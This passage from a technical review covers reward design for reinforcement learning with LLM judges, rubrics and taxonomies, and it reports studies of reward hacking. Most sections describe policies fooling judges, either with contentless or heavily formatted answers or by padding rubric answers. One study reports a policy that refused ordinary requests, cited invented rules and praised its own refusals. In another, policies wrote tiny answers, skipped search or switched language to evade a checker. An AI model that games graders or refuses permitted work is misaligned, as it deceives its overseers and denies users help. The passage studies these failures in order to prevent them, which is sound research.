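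Exposure may also explain why no policy exploited the base model of Huang and colleagues' failed judge in training, even though that model accepted many contentless answers in tests. When Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems with both judges, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three random seeds and its base model with only one.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. On these problems, few other answers in a group earned a reward, so an accepted fake received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

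Blocking a single pattern only briefly delayed exploitation. In two repeated runs, a rule rejected the pattern the policy had exploited the first time. The policy switched to a different pattern, and exploitation began 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Formatting in place of facts

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a failure in one of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four reward mixtures. GPT-4o judged the answers to HotpotQA questions, using the long SimpleQA prompt that *ListQA* also adapted.

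The run that failed trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then GPT-4o began accepting far more of the policy's answers to SimpleQA questions, which were not part of the training. At the end, it judged 31.3% of the answers to 150 of these questions correct, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model. A simple string check found the reference answer or its main words in only 6.7% of the answers, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. (The training curve reached about 95% judged correct, and the post does not explain the difference from 31.3%.)

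The policy had started to write longer answers with headings, bold type, bullet points and invented background sections. Random errors by the judge could not explain the scores, because five gradings of the same SimpleQA answers all fell between 32% and 34%.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Jinyan Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, and had the same judge regrade them. Su repeated the reformatting with a second OpenAI model. The table shows the share of answers judged correct.

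| Policy and test | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

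Reformatting raised the scores of the normal policies by 7 to 17 points. The policy that had exploited the judge lost points in three of its four tests, as expected if its answers already had the favoured format, but gained ten points in the other. However, a model that reformats an answer may also correct it or remove a hedge, and the post does not report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. Such changes could also explain the larger gains with the second model.

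Su then replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line version, under which the judge checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and removed the randomness from the verdicts. The problem has not appeared in any later run.

One failed run cannot show that the old prompt was the cause. Four of the 16 runs rewarded only mathematics, so 12 used the GPT-4o judge with the old prompt. Of those, 11 stayed normal. If one run in 12 fails by chance, ten new runs have a 42% chance of all staying normal even if the new prompt makes no difference. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 35 normal runs, and the post says only that there were many. The most direct test would be to repeat the failed run with the new prompt, but the post doesn't report doing so.

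### Refusals that a reasoning judge rated highly

Longer answers usually have no single reference, so the judge has to assess overall quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave a score directly. They then trained three policies on open-ended requests and had the large model rescore the results.

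With the judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward while the large model's scores fell. Neither a bigger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, though the bigger judge delayed it.

With the reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, but when the researchers inspected 100 answers from an 8B Llama policy, they found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against each one, and then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. GPT-4.1, the judge they used for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, rated the policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already contained safeguards against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this strategy did not help.

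The judges' agreement with the large model on a fixed set of answers did not predict how training with them would turn out. A 14B judge that scored answers directly agreed with the large model slightly more than a 4B reasoning judge did (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the large model's ratings fell for the policies trained with the 14B judge and rose for those trained with the 4B judge.

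The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's written reasoning, so they may have copied its blind spots as well as its standards. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the policies again satisfied only the training judge. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the experiment does not show whether a judge from another developer would have accepted the refusals.

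### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric splits the grading of a long answer into smaller decisions. It lists weighted criteria for one question, and the judge decides which ones the answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but did not affect the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

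On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

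The errors were of three kinds, each about a third of the total. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited content the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Accepting "blue-winged warbler" for "golden-winged warbler" would be an error of the third kind. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

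Better judging did not fully solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the policy trained on medicine with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Adding material was the easiest way to earn more reward, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that check its accuracy or penalise unwanted content.

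Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and a program computes

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In each run, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak judge's reward, however, kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. A developer could use the gap's peak to decide when to stop training.

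### A checker whose repairs exposed new shortcuts

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a 7B agent to search medical texts and answer patients' questions. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims and checked them against the retrieved evidence. A supported claim scored +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The average of these scores raised or lowered a reward for matching the reference answer.

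Under this rule, one safe claim is worth more than a thorough answer with a single mistake. With full confidence, an answer with one supported claim averages 1, while an answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim averages (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75. Training with the checker led to three shortcuts in turn:

| What the policy did | How the researchers noticed | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
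| Wrote very short answers | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters | A penalty for answers under 50 characters or without answer markers | Length recovered to 216 characters |
| Stopped searching | 98% of attempts made no search | A bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of attempts searched, but length fell to 141 characters |
| Switched to Chinese, which the checker's English prompt did not cover | Language of the answers | An instruction to answer in English | The switching stopped |

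When Ji and colleagues used a small classifier trained on pairs of clinical sentences as the checker, the shortcuts did not appear. The classifier approved 54% of claims, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini, and they conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one. The evidence for this is thin, because the two policies had BERTScores of 0.600 and 0.591 with one training run each, and the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.601 once all the repairs were in place. With a different 4B policy, the classifier approved 85% of claims and the same sequence of shortcuts still did not appear, so the approval rate alone doesn't predict the shortcuts.

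### Negative credit for wrong statements

The rubric rewards in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues encouraged padding because a wrong statement on a topic usually lowered the reward no more than leaving the topic out. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) penalizes wrong statements more than omissions in answers to open-ended medical questions. A judge scores each criterion +1 if the answer gets it right, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long answers.

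The change gives the policy an incentive to omit statements it is unsure of. Suppose a statement about a criterion is correct with probability q and otherwise wrong. If the judge gives 1 for correct and 0 for anything else, adding the statement raises the expected reward by q, so including it helps whenever q is above zero. With negative credit, a wrong statement scores −1, and adding the statement changes the expected reward by q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half.

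With the same criteria and a 4B policy, negative credit raised the average over six medical benchmarks from 49.3 to 51.5 but lowered the average over three general benchmarks from 64.7 to 63.0. The complete method, which also compares pairs of answers when every reward in a group is equal, produced the shortest answers of all the versions Zhu and colleagues compared. They take this and the higher training rewards under ordinary scoring as evidence that ordinary scoring encouraged padding. The difference in rewards is weak evidence, because subtracting points for errors lowers the reward even when the answers are the same. The medical gain is better evidence, though it comes from one training run per version.

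The same scoring could discourage hedges in short answers. If the judge marked each name separately, "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" would earn 1 − 1 = 0. But false rejections would be more harmful. If the judge failed to recognize the name "Vermivora chrysoptera" and marked it wrong, the answer would score −1, which is worse than no answer.

### Comparing the remedies

**Judging only the extracted answer** keeps headings, invented background and self-praise away from the judge if the policy writes them outside the answer field. None of these studies tested this method on its own. Its effect also depends on what the program does when it finds no answer. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the program sent the judge the last 1,000 characters of such responses, and the planted patterns reached the judge that way. Giving these responses zero reward would have prevented this, but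 the policy could still learn to put an empty phrase in the answer field.

**Negative examples** have the clearest before-and-after evidence. They cut a 7B judge's worst false acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, that test used fixed responses, and a policy in training can find new ones. The xVerify judges, which give a verdict without written reasoning, have stronger evidence because they were tested in actual training. No policy exploited the 0.5B version in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and the 3B version held up in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Omitting the reasoning cannot be enough by itself, because in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, all the judges that scored directly failed. Those judges had no reference answer to compare with.

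**A judge from another model family** has proved useful for detecting problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine in which, every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family both grade the policy's answers to questions unlike those in training. The developer tracks both the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies such comparisons by treating a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defining reward hacking as growth in the bias during training. A second judge can expose that growth only if it does not share the bias. In Jinyan Su's run, GPT-4o graded both the training and the test answers, so the test score rose along with the reward.

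**A string check** that only accepts obvious matches does not protect the judge. In the failed run by Huang and colleagues, the judge still saw every answer that the check rejected, including the empty ones. The check is more useful as a monitor. In Jinyan Su's run, it showed that the share of answers containing the reference had not risen. A growing gap between the judge's score and the string-match rate can also mean that the policy is learning correct paraphrases, so a developer needs to read some of the answers that only the judge accepted.

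**Tracking length and format** takes almost no effort and would have given a warning in most of these cases. Responses became much shorter in the runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, and longer in those by Jinyan Su and by Mahmoud and colleagues, so an upper limit on length would have missed the first two. The number of searches, the language of the answers and the share of answers with headings are also worth recording. These records have to cover the whole run, because trouble can start late. It began after about 400 steps in Jinyan Su's run, and the scores for the refusing policies rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

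## How should a class name be rewarded when a broader name is also true?

A photograph of a golden-winged warbler can also be correctly labeled "warbler" or "bird". Traditional image classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, which usually contains only one of these names. In open-world classification, the model has no list and can answer a question such as "What type of object is in this image?" with any name. The data still contains only one narrow reference name for each image, so the developer has to decide how much to reward a broader name that is also true.

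### Vagueness or guessing

Suppose the policy assigns probability 1 to the bird being a warbler, and its best guess at the species has a probability q of being right. The right species earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "warbler" earns b. Guessing the species earns q on average, so it is better than answering "warbler" only if q > b.

If a broader true name earns as much as the reference name (b = 1), guessing a more specific name never raises the expected reward, and a policy with any doubt about "warbler" does better to answer "bird". If only the reference name earns anything (b = 0), a guess at the species with a 1% chance of being right beats "warbler". For values in between, the policy should name the species when its chance of being right is above b, so with b = 0.5 it should do so whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

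*TIAR* (2026) makes the same calculation for models that may decline to answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident, however hard the question is. *TIAR* therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. Angheben and colleagues also use the group to set a standard, but for how specific an answer should be.

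### Six categories and two measures

The SpeciaRL method uses an LLM judge to compare each answer with the reference name and put it in one of six categories. The judge does not see the image.

| Category | Meaning | Example for "golden-winged warbler" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | a different thing, a malformed name or several options | "blue-winged warbler" | none |
| Abstain | a refusal to answer | "I don't know" | 1 |
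| Generic | true but much broader | "bird" | 2 |
| Less Specific | a closely related parent category | "warbler" | 3 |
| Specific | the same name or a synonym | "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 4 |
| More Specific | a subtype or single instance | "male golden-winged warbler" | 4 |

The judge's prompt instructs it to accept scientific names and to label any answer with several options, such as "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler", as Wrong.

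Two measures summarise the categories. For n answers, of which n_W are Wrong,

correctness = 1 − n_W / n
specificity = average of (score / 4) over the answers that are not Wrong

Angheben and colleagues combine correctness and specificity by taking their harmonic mean, which gives vague models fairly high scores. A model that answered every question with a Generic name would have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for a harmonic mean of 0.67. Even a model that always refused would get 0.40.

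### A standard set by the group

A strict reward gives 1 to Specific and More Specific answers and 0 to everything else. SpeciaRL's reward instead depends on the best category that any answer in the group reached:

reward = 1 if the answer's category is at least as high as the best in its group, and 0 otherwise

There are two exceptions. If the best answer is More Specific, a Specific one also earns 1, and if every answer is Wrong, they all earn 0.

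If the six answers to the bird photograph from earlier sections form one group, the best category is Specific, so the two correct names earn 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantage is +1.41 for each correct name and −0.71 for each of the others. The strict reward would give the same advantages, and "warbler" would be penalized as much as the wrong species.

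If the two correct names are removed, as if the policy did not know the species, the best remaining category is Less Specific, so "warbler" earns 1. The rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantage of "warbler" is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73. The table compares this reward with the strict reward and with fixed partial credit of 0.75 for Less Specific and 0.5 for Generic.

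| Answer | Advantage, strict | Advantage, fixed partial credit | Advantage, SpeciaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warbler" | 0 | +1.35 | +1.73 |
| "bird" | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| "blue-winged warbler" | 0 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | 0 | −0.96 | −0.58 |

SpeciaRL therefore differs from the strict reward only when no answer in the group names the species. The model learns nothing from such a group under the strict reward, while SpeciaRL reinforces the narrowest true name. Fixed partial credit also scores "bird" above the wrong answers, whereas SpeciaRL scores them the same.

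How much guessing SpeciaRL encourages depends on the rest of the group, because "warbler" earns 1 only if no other answer names the species. Suppose the other nine answers in a group of ten all make the same guess. They are all wrong with probability 1 − q, so joining them pays if q is above one half. If the nine guesses are independent, they are all wrong with probability (1 − q)⁹, and guessing pays once q is above about 18%. In a group of 15, that threshold falls to 13%. (These figures compare average rewards and ignore GRPO's normalisation.)

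### Training on birds and testing on food

Angheben and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on 3,000 bird photographs with ten answers per photograph. They tested it on flowers, food and pets, which they call fine-grained, and on cars and aircraft, which they call very fine-grained. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judged the answers in training and Llama 3 72B judged them in the tests, so that the trained model could not score well just by suiting one judge. On fine-grained answers, the two judges chose the same category 90% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

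Before training, the model often gave a vague answer when it could have given a narrower one. With one attempt per image, 39.4% of its fine-grained answers were Generic and 15.4% were Wrong. When the researchers kept the best of 64 attempts, those shares fell to 18.7% and 1.6%. Some of the improvement must come from lucky guesses, which are more likely with 64 attempts.

The next table gives the fine-grained results after training. The supervised model learned from reasoning that the original model wrote when given the correct label.

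| Training | Specific or narrower | Generic | Wrong | Specificity | Correctness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.4% | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.790 |
| None, prompted to "be specific" | 51.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.822 |
| Supervised | 66.8% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.866 |
| Strict reward | 56.8% | 16.2% | 21.5% | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Partial credit for Less Specific | 67.5% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.875 |
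| Partial credit for Less Specific and Generic | 64.7% | 17.7% | 12.6% | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
| The same, plus 0.25 for Abstain | 65.3% | 11.5% | 16.5% | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.871 |
| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 10.7% | 15.2% | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.883 |

The strict reward raised the share of Wrong answers by six points, as the calculation with b = 0 would predict. SpeciaRL made the names much narrower but barely changed the share of Wrong answers.

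The best version of fixed partial credit scored only 0.005 below SpeciaRL on the harmonic mean and made the fewest mistakes of all, so a developer who cares most about avoiding wrong names might prefer it. The gap is also too small to trust without repeated runs. Adding a small reward for abstaining raised the share of Wrong answers from 12.6% to 16.5%, even though the trained model never abstained. This suggests two runs can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the reward.

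When either of two variants replaced the original GRPO, SpeciaRL still made fewer mistakes than the strict reward, by 1.9 and 3.2 points. With one variant, the strict reward produced names just as narrow as SpeciaRL's (specificity 0.951 against 0.952). Its low specificity in the main table may therefore be partly due to that particular run, but the strict reward led to more mistakes than SpeciaRL with all three update rules.

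The number of answers per image mattered more than the choice between SpeciaRL and partial credit. Five answers gave the same harmonic mean as ten, but 15 lowered it to 0.824, about the same as with the strict reward. A larger group of answers is more likely to include a lucky guess, which makes SpeciaRL behave like the strict reward for that image. This fits the rise in Wrong answers from 15.2% to 19.0%, but it doesn't explain why Generic answers doubled to 22.2%. Angheben and colleagues point to another study in which GRPO did worse with larger groups.

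### Where the wrong answers went

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The table shows the share of Wrong answers on each test set.

| Test set | Untrained | Strict reward | SpeciaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (the training subject) | 11.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Flowers | 12.7% | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| Pets | 20.4% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Food | 13.2% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| Cars | 9.4% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
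| Aircraft | 6.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

On new bird photographs, the strict reward did slightly better than SpeciaRL, with a harmonic mean of 0.968 against 0.965. Both policies had learned the species, so they had little need to give a broader name. The policy trained with the strict reward made its extra mistakes on subjects it had not been trained on, where it had learned to give narrow names but not which ones were right.

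SpeciaRL reduced this problem but did not remove it. Its mistakes rose by nearly six percentage points on food and 14 on aircraft. Averaged over cars and aircraft, the share of Wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%, while the harmonic mean improved from 0.692 to 0.830. Whether this is progress depends on how much a wrong aircraft name matters. The untrained model's 0.692 was barely above the 0.67 a model would get by always giving a Generic name, so the harmonic mean had a lot of room to rise as the names became narrower.

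The More Specific category lets a policy add invented detail to a correct name without losing reward, because the judge is given only the two names. It can check that an answer names a kind of daisy, but not that the photograph shows that kind. On flowers, More Specific answers rose from 0.1% before training to 13.6% with SpeciaRL. If all of them were wrong, correctness would be 75.9% instead of 89.5%. Many may well be right, but someone who can identify the flowers would have to check them.

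As another side effect, the trained policy sometimes wrote "Felis catus" where "cat" would do. This was harmless, and the judge correctly marked the answer as Generic. The researchers suspect the policy learned this habit from earning rewards for scientific names of birds.

Random errors by the judge did little damage. In runs with 1,000 bird photographs, the researchers moved some verdicts at random to a higher or lower category. Changing 10% of the verdicts lowered the harmonic mean from 0.883 to 0.877, and changing 25% lowered it to 0.874. Invented detail is a different kind of error because the judge would accept it every time.

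### When four metrics disagree

Angheben and colleagues also scored the models with four metrics that Conti, Mancini and colleagues had proposed in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025):

- Text inclusion is containment match.
- Llama inclusion is the verdict of a small LLM judge, Llama 3.2 3B.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the whole answer and the reference.
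- Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and takes the highest cosine of any part, so that extra words do not lower the score.

On cars and aircraft, these metrics ranked the models in very different orders. The table also includes LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, which Conti and colleagues had tested without further training.

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
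|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 16.4 | 70.4 | 45.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, strict reward | 21.9 | 68.2 | 49.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SpeciaRL | 24.9 | 63.8 | 50.5 | 75.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision's answers never contained the reference, yet the Llama judge accepted 76.7% of them, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. This is probably because the judge is instructed to accept any answer that describes the target, and "car" describes every car in the test. The strict reward and SpeciaRL both made Qwen's names narrower and lowered its Llama inclusion, partly because narrower names are more often wrong. If a developer used Llama inclusion as the reward, it would act like b = 1 and train the policy to answer "car".

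Concept similarity has the opposite fault, because it can score a wrong name above a correct but generic one. For a picture of caprese salad, Llama marked "food" correct and "creamy sauce" wrong, but "creamy sauce" was closer to the reference in the embedding space. Conti and colleagues therefore use both metrics. They sort answers into four groups by whether Llama marked them correct and whether their concept similarity makes them specific or generic, with the threshold at 0.6. They chose that threshold arbitrarily, and it can only be a rough guide to how specific a name is.

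Some answers that the metrics reject correctly describe another part of the picture. When Conti and colleagues ran an image-tagging model on the same photographs, between 30% and 60% of each tested model's wrong answers closely matched one of the tags. Clearer questions can help. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of about an object turned an average of 12.5% of generic answers into specific ones, but telling the models to "be specific" increased their mistakes.

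The choice of metric can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) trace conflicting reports about these models to evaluation methods that overstate or understate their accuracy. Earlier work using string matching found that models do better when they choose from a list. When Kisel and colleagues assigned each free answer to the class with the nearest embedding, half the models did better without the list.

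### Scoring by position in a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a tree of categories, such as the biological classification of species. It gives the relation between two names directly, so nobody has to ask a judge whether "warbler" is a close or a distant parent. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score answers by the path from the root of the tree to each name. Let P be the set of categories on the path to the answer and R the set on the path to the reference, including both ends. Then

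hierarchical precision = |P ∩ R| / |P|
hierarchical recall = |P ∩ R| / |R|

Precision falls when the answer leaves the correct path, and recall falls when it stops too early. Hierarchical F1 is their harmonic mean.

The path to the golden-winged warbler has seven steps: animals, chordates, birds, perching birds, New World warblers, the genus *Vermivora* and the species. The blue-winged warbler belongs to the same genus, so the two paths differ only at the last step.

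| Answer | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "golden-winged warbler" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "warbler" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| "bird" | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| "blue-winged warbler" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Precision, recall and F1 are each unsafe as a reward on their own. Precision gives full marks to "animal" for every bird, while recall and F1 both rank the wrong species above "warbler". A simple fix is to use recall as the reward only when precision is 1, and to give a wrong name zero. "Warbler" then gets fixed partial credit of b = 0.71. The depth of the tree sets how confident the policy should be before it commits to a more specific name, so an extra rank between family and species would change that threshold. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that even expert-made taxonomies divide some branches more finely than others, and suggest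 that experts could weight the steps.

Precision and recall show differences between models that are lost in a single accuracy figure. On photographs of 10,000 species, GPT-4 came first by exact match but not by hierarchical precision, because it gave narrower names and more of them were wrong. LLaVA came last by exact match but had high hierarchical precision, because its names were broad but rarely wrong.

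Embedding similarity can't replace the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared sentence-embedding similarity with hierarchical precision for 100,000 pairs of names from the same species taxonomy. The rank correlation was 0.02, so similarity was almost useless for judging whether a name was on the right branch.

Placing the answer in the tree is the hard part. The researchers placed 416 model answers by hand and then tested automatic methods on them. The best method combined string matching with embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It found the exact category for 47.1% of the answers, compared with 17.5% for exact match. Its hierarchical F1 over all 416 answers was 0.80. Even a small placement error can cause an answer that names the wrong species to be scored as correct.

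### Choosing between a taxonomy and a judge

Developers avoid the placement problem by requiring the policy to answer in the taxonomy's own terms. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) trains a model to assign patents to a section, a class and a subclass, and gives credit for each correct level, with more for finer levels. The label has all three levels, so the model cannot earn reward by being vague, and credit for a near miss does not discourage it from giving a specific answer. *TaxonRL* (2026) trains a model to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and adds a reward for correctly naming the order, family and genus along the way. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) keeps a plain right-or-wrong reward and uses the taxonomy only to structure the model's reasoning.

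A taxonomy is a better choice than a judge when experts agree on one, most answers are names that a program can look up, and the developer needs the same answer to earn the same reward every time. Species meet these conditions well if the lookup table includes both common and scientific names. The taxonomy also records that the blue-winged warbler is a separate species, which a judge would have to recall.

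A judge is more practical where categories overlap or nobody has arranged them in a tree. Caprese salad is a salad, a starter and an Italian dish, so it has no single parent category. There are several competing emotion wheels, and the names researchers give to a network's internal features have no standard hierarchy. Angheben and colleagues chose a judge because a taxonomy that covers every possible answer is hard to obtain. But the line between Less Specific and Generic then depends on the judge's opinion. When they reworded the judge's prompt in three ways, the judge chose the same category for 90% to 95% of the answers.

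Caching verdicts can make the judge fast. Short names recur often, so the researchers saved every verdict and reused it whenever the same answer was compared with the same reference. Once the cache had filled up, grading a batch of 2,560 answers usually took a second or less. The cache also makes verdicts repeatable, and a developer can review it and correct the most common entries.

A short list of names at several levels is a compromise between the two. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) does this for factual questions, storing accepted answers in order from finest to coarsest. An answer that matches level i gets a weight of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how quickly the weight falls. The paper uses these weights for evaluation, but they would also work as fixed partial credit. With λ = 0.5, "warbler" at the second level would earn 0.61 and "bird" at the third 0.37, so the policy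 would earn more on average by naming the species once it had more than a 61% chance of being right.

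## Can the probability of the reference answer replace the comparison?

All the rewards so far compare something the policy wrote with the reference answer. But a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write, so a program can instead compute how likely the policy was to write the reference answer. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with rewards based on this probability, mostly on science and mathematics questions.

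### Scoring the reasoning

In VeriFree, the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The program appends the reference answer and runs the policy once over the whole text to find the probability of each reference token. The reward is the product of these probabilities:

reward = π(y* | x, z)

where π is the policy, x the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer. If "golden-winged warbler" were three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 after some reasoning about the photograph, that reasoning would earn 0.44.

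The update has two parts. The first makes the reasoning more probable if it received a higher reward than the other attempts at the same question. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, using supervised training weighted by the reward. Reasoning that points to a different answer gets a low reward, so it has little influence on the second part.

When the program joins the two texts, the tokenizer may merge the end of the marker before the answer with the characters that follow, producing tokens the policy would not have written. To avoid this, VeriFree cuts the text just before the marker's last character. Training was unstable when the cut came after the full marker.

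### The link with exact match

Suppose the policy did write an answer y after the reasoning z, and earned 1 only if y was identical to the reference. Its average reward over all the answers it might write would be

sum over y of π(y | x, z) × [y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

where the bracket is 1 if the two strings are equal and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum survives. The probability reward is therefore exactly what exact match would pay on average, and it pushes training in the same direction.

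The probability of the reference answer is a less noisy reward than exact match. Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.6 after half of the policy's attempts at reasoning and 0.2 after the other half. Both rewards average 0.4, but the exact-match reward is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the probability reward is 0.6 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.04. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* proves that the gradient estimate from the probability reward never has a higher variance than the one from exact match.

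This helps most on hard questions, where often no answer in a group exactly matches the reference. The probability reward is still higher for reasoning that gives the reference a probability of 0.03 than for reasoning that gives it 0.01.

### Two names for one bird

The same derivation shows that the reward, like exact match, gives no credit for other wordings. It is slightly stricter than exact match, because a program can't normalise capitals and full stops in answers the policy never writes. The table compares two pieces of reasoning about the bird photograph, using invented probabilities.

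| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "golden-winged warbler" | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Probability of "blue-winged warbler" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Reward with one reference | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Reward with both correct names | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Reasoning A leads to a correct name 90% of the time and B only 55% of the time, but with a single reference the update favours B. Adding up the probabilities of all the names in an alias set A corrects this:

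reward = sum over a in A of π(a | x, z)

The formula adds the probabilities of the names, whereas string comparison takes the best match, because the policy can write only one of the names as its answer. Each name also has to include the marker that closes the answer. Otherwise the probability of "golden-winged warbler" would include every answer that starts with those words, even the hedge "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler".

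Each extra name requires another pass through the model, which is manageable for a species with two or three names. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that the sum takes a lot of computation or becomes impossible when a matcher would accept more strings than a program can list.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* tested extra wordings of the reference answer on 12,000 mathematics problems. An 8B model supplied answers, and a rule-based matcher kept the correct ones. A 1.7B policy trained with these additional references did only slightly better than one trained without them. Extra references might help more with names and descriptions, whose wording varies more than that of mathematical answers.

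When Tang and colleagues trained a policy with a rule-based matcher, its accuracy on test questions rose, but the probability it assigned to the stored answers did not. The matcher accepted many forms of each answer, so training did not reward the stored form more than the others.

### What the variants change

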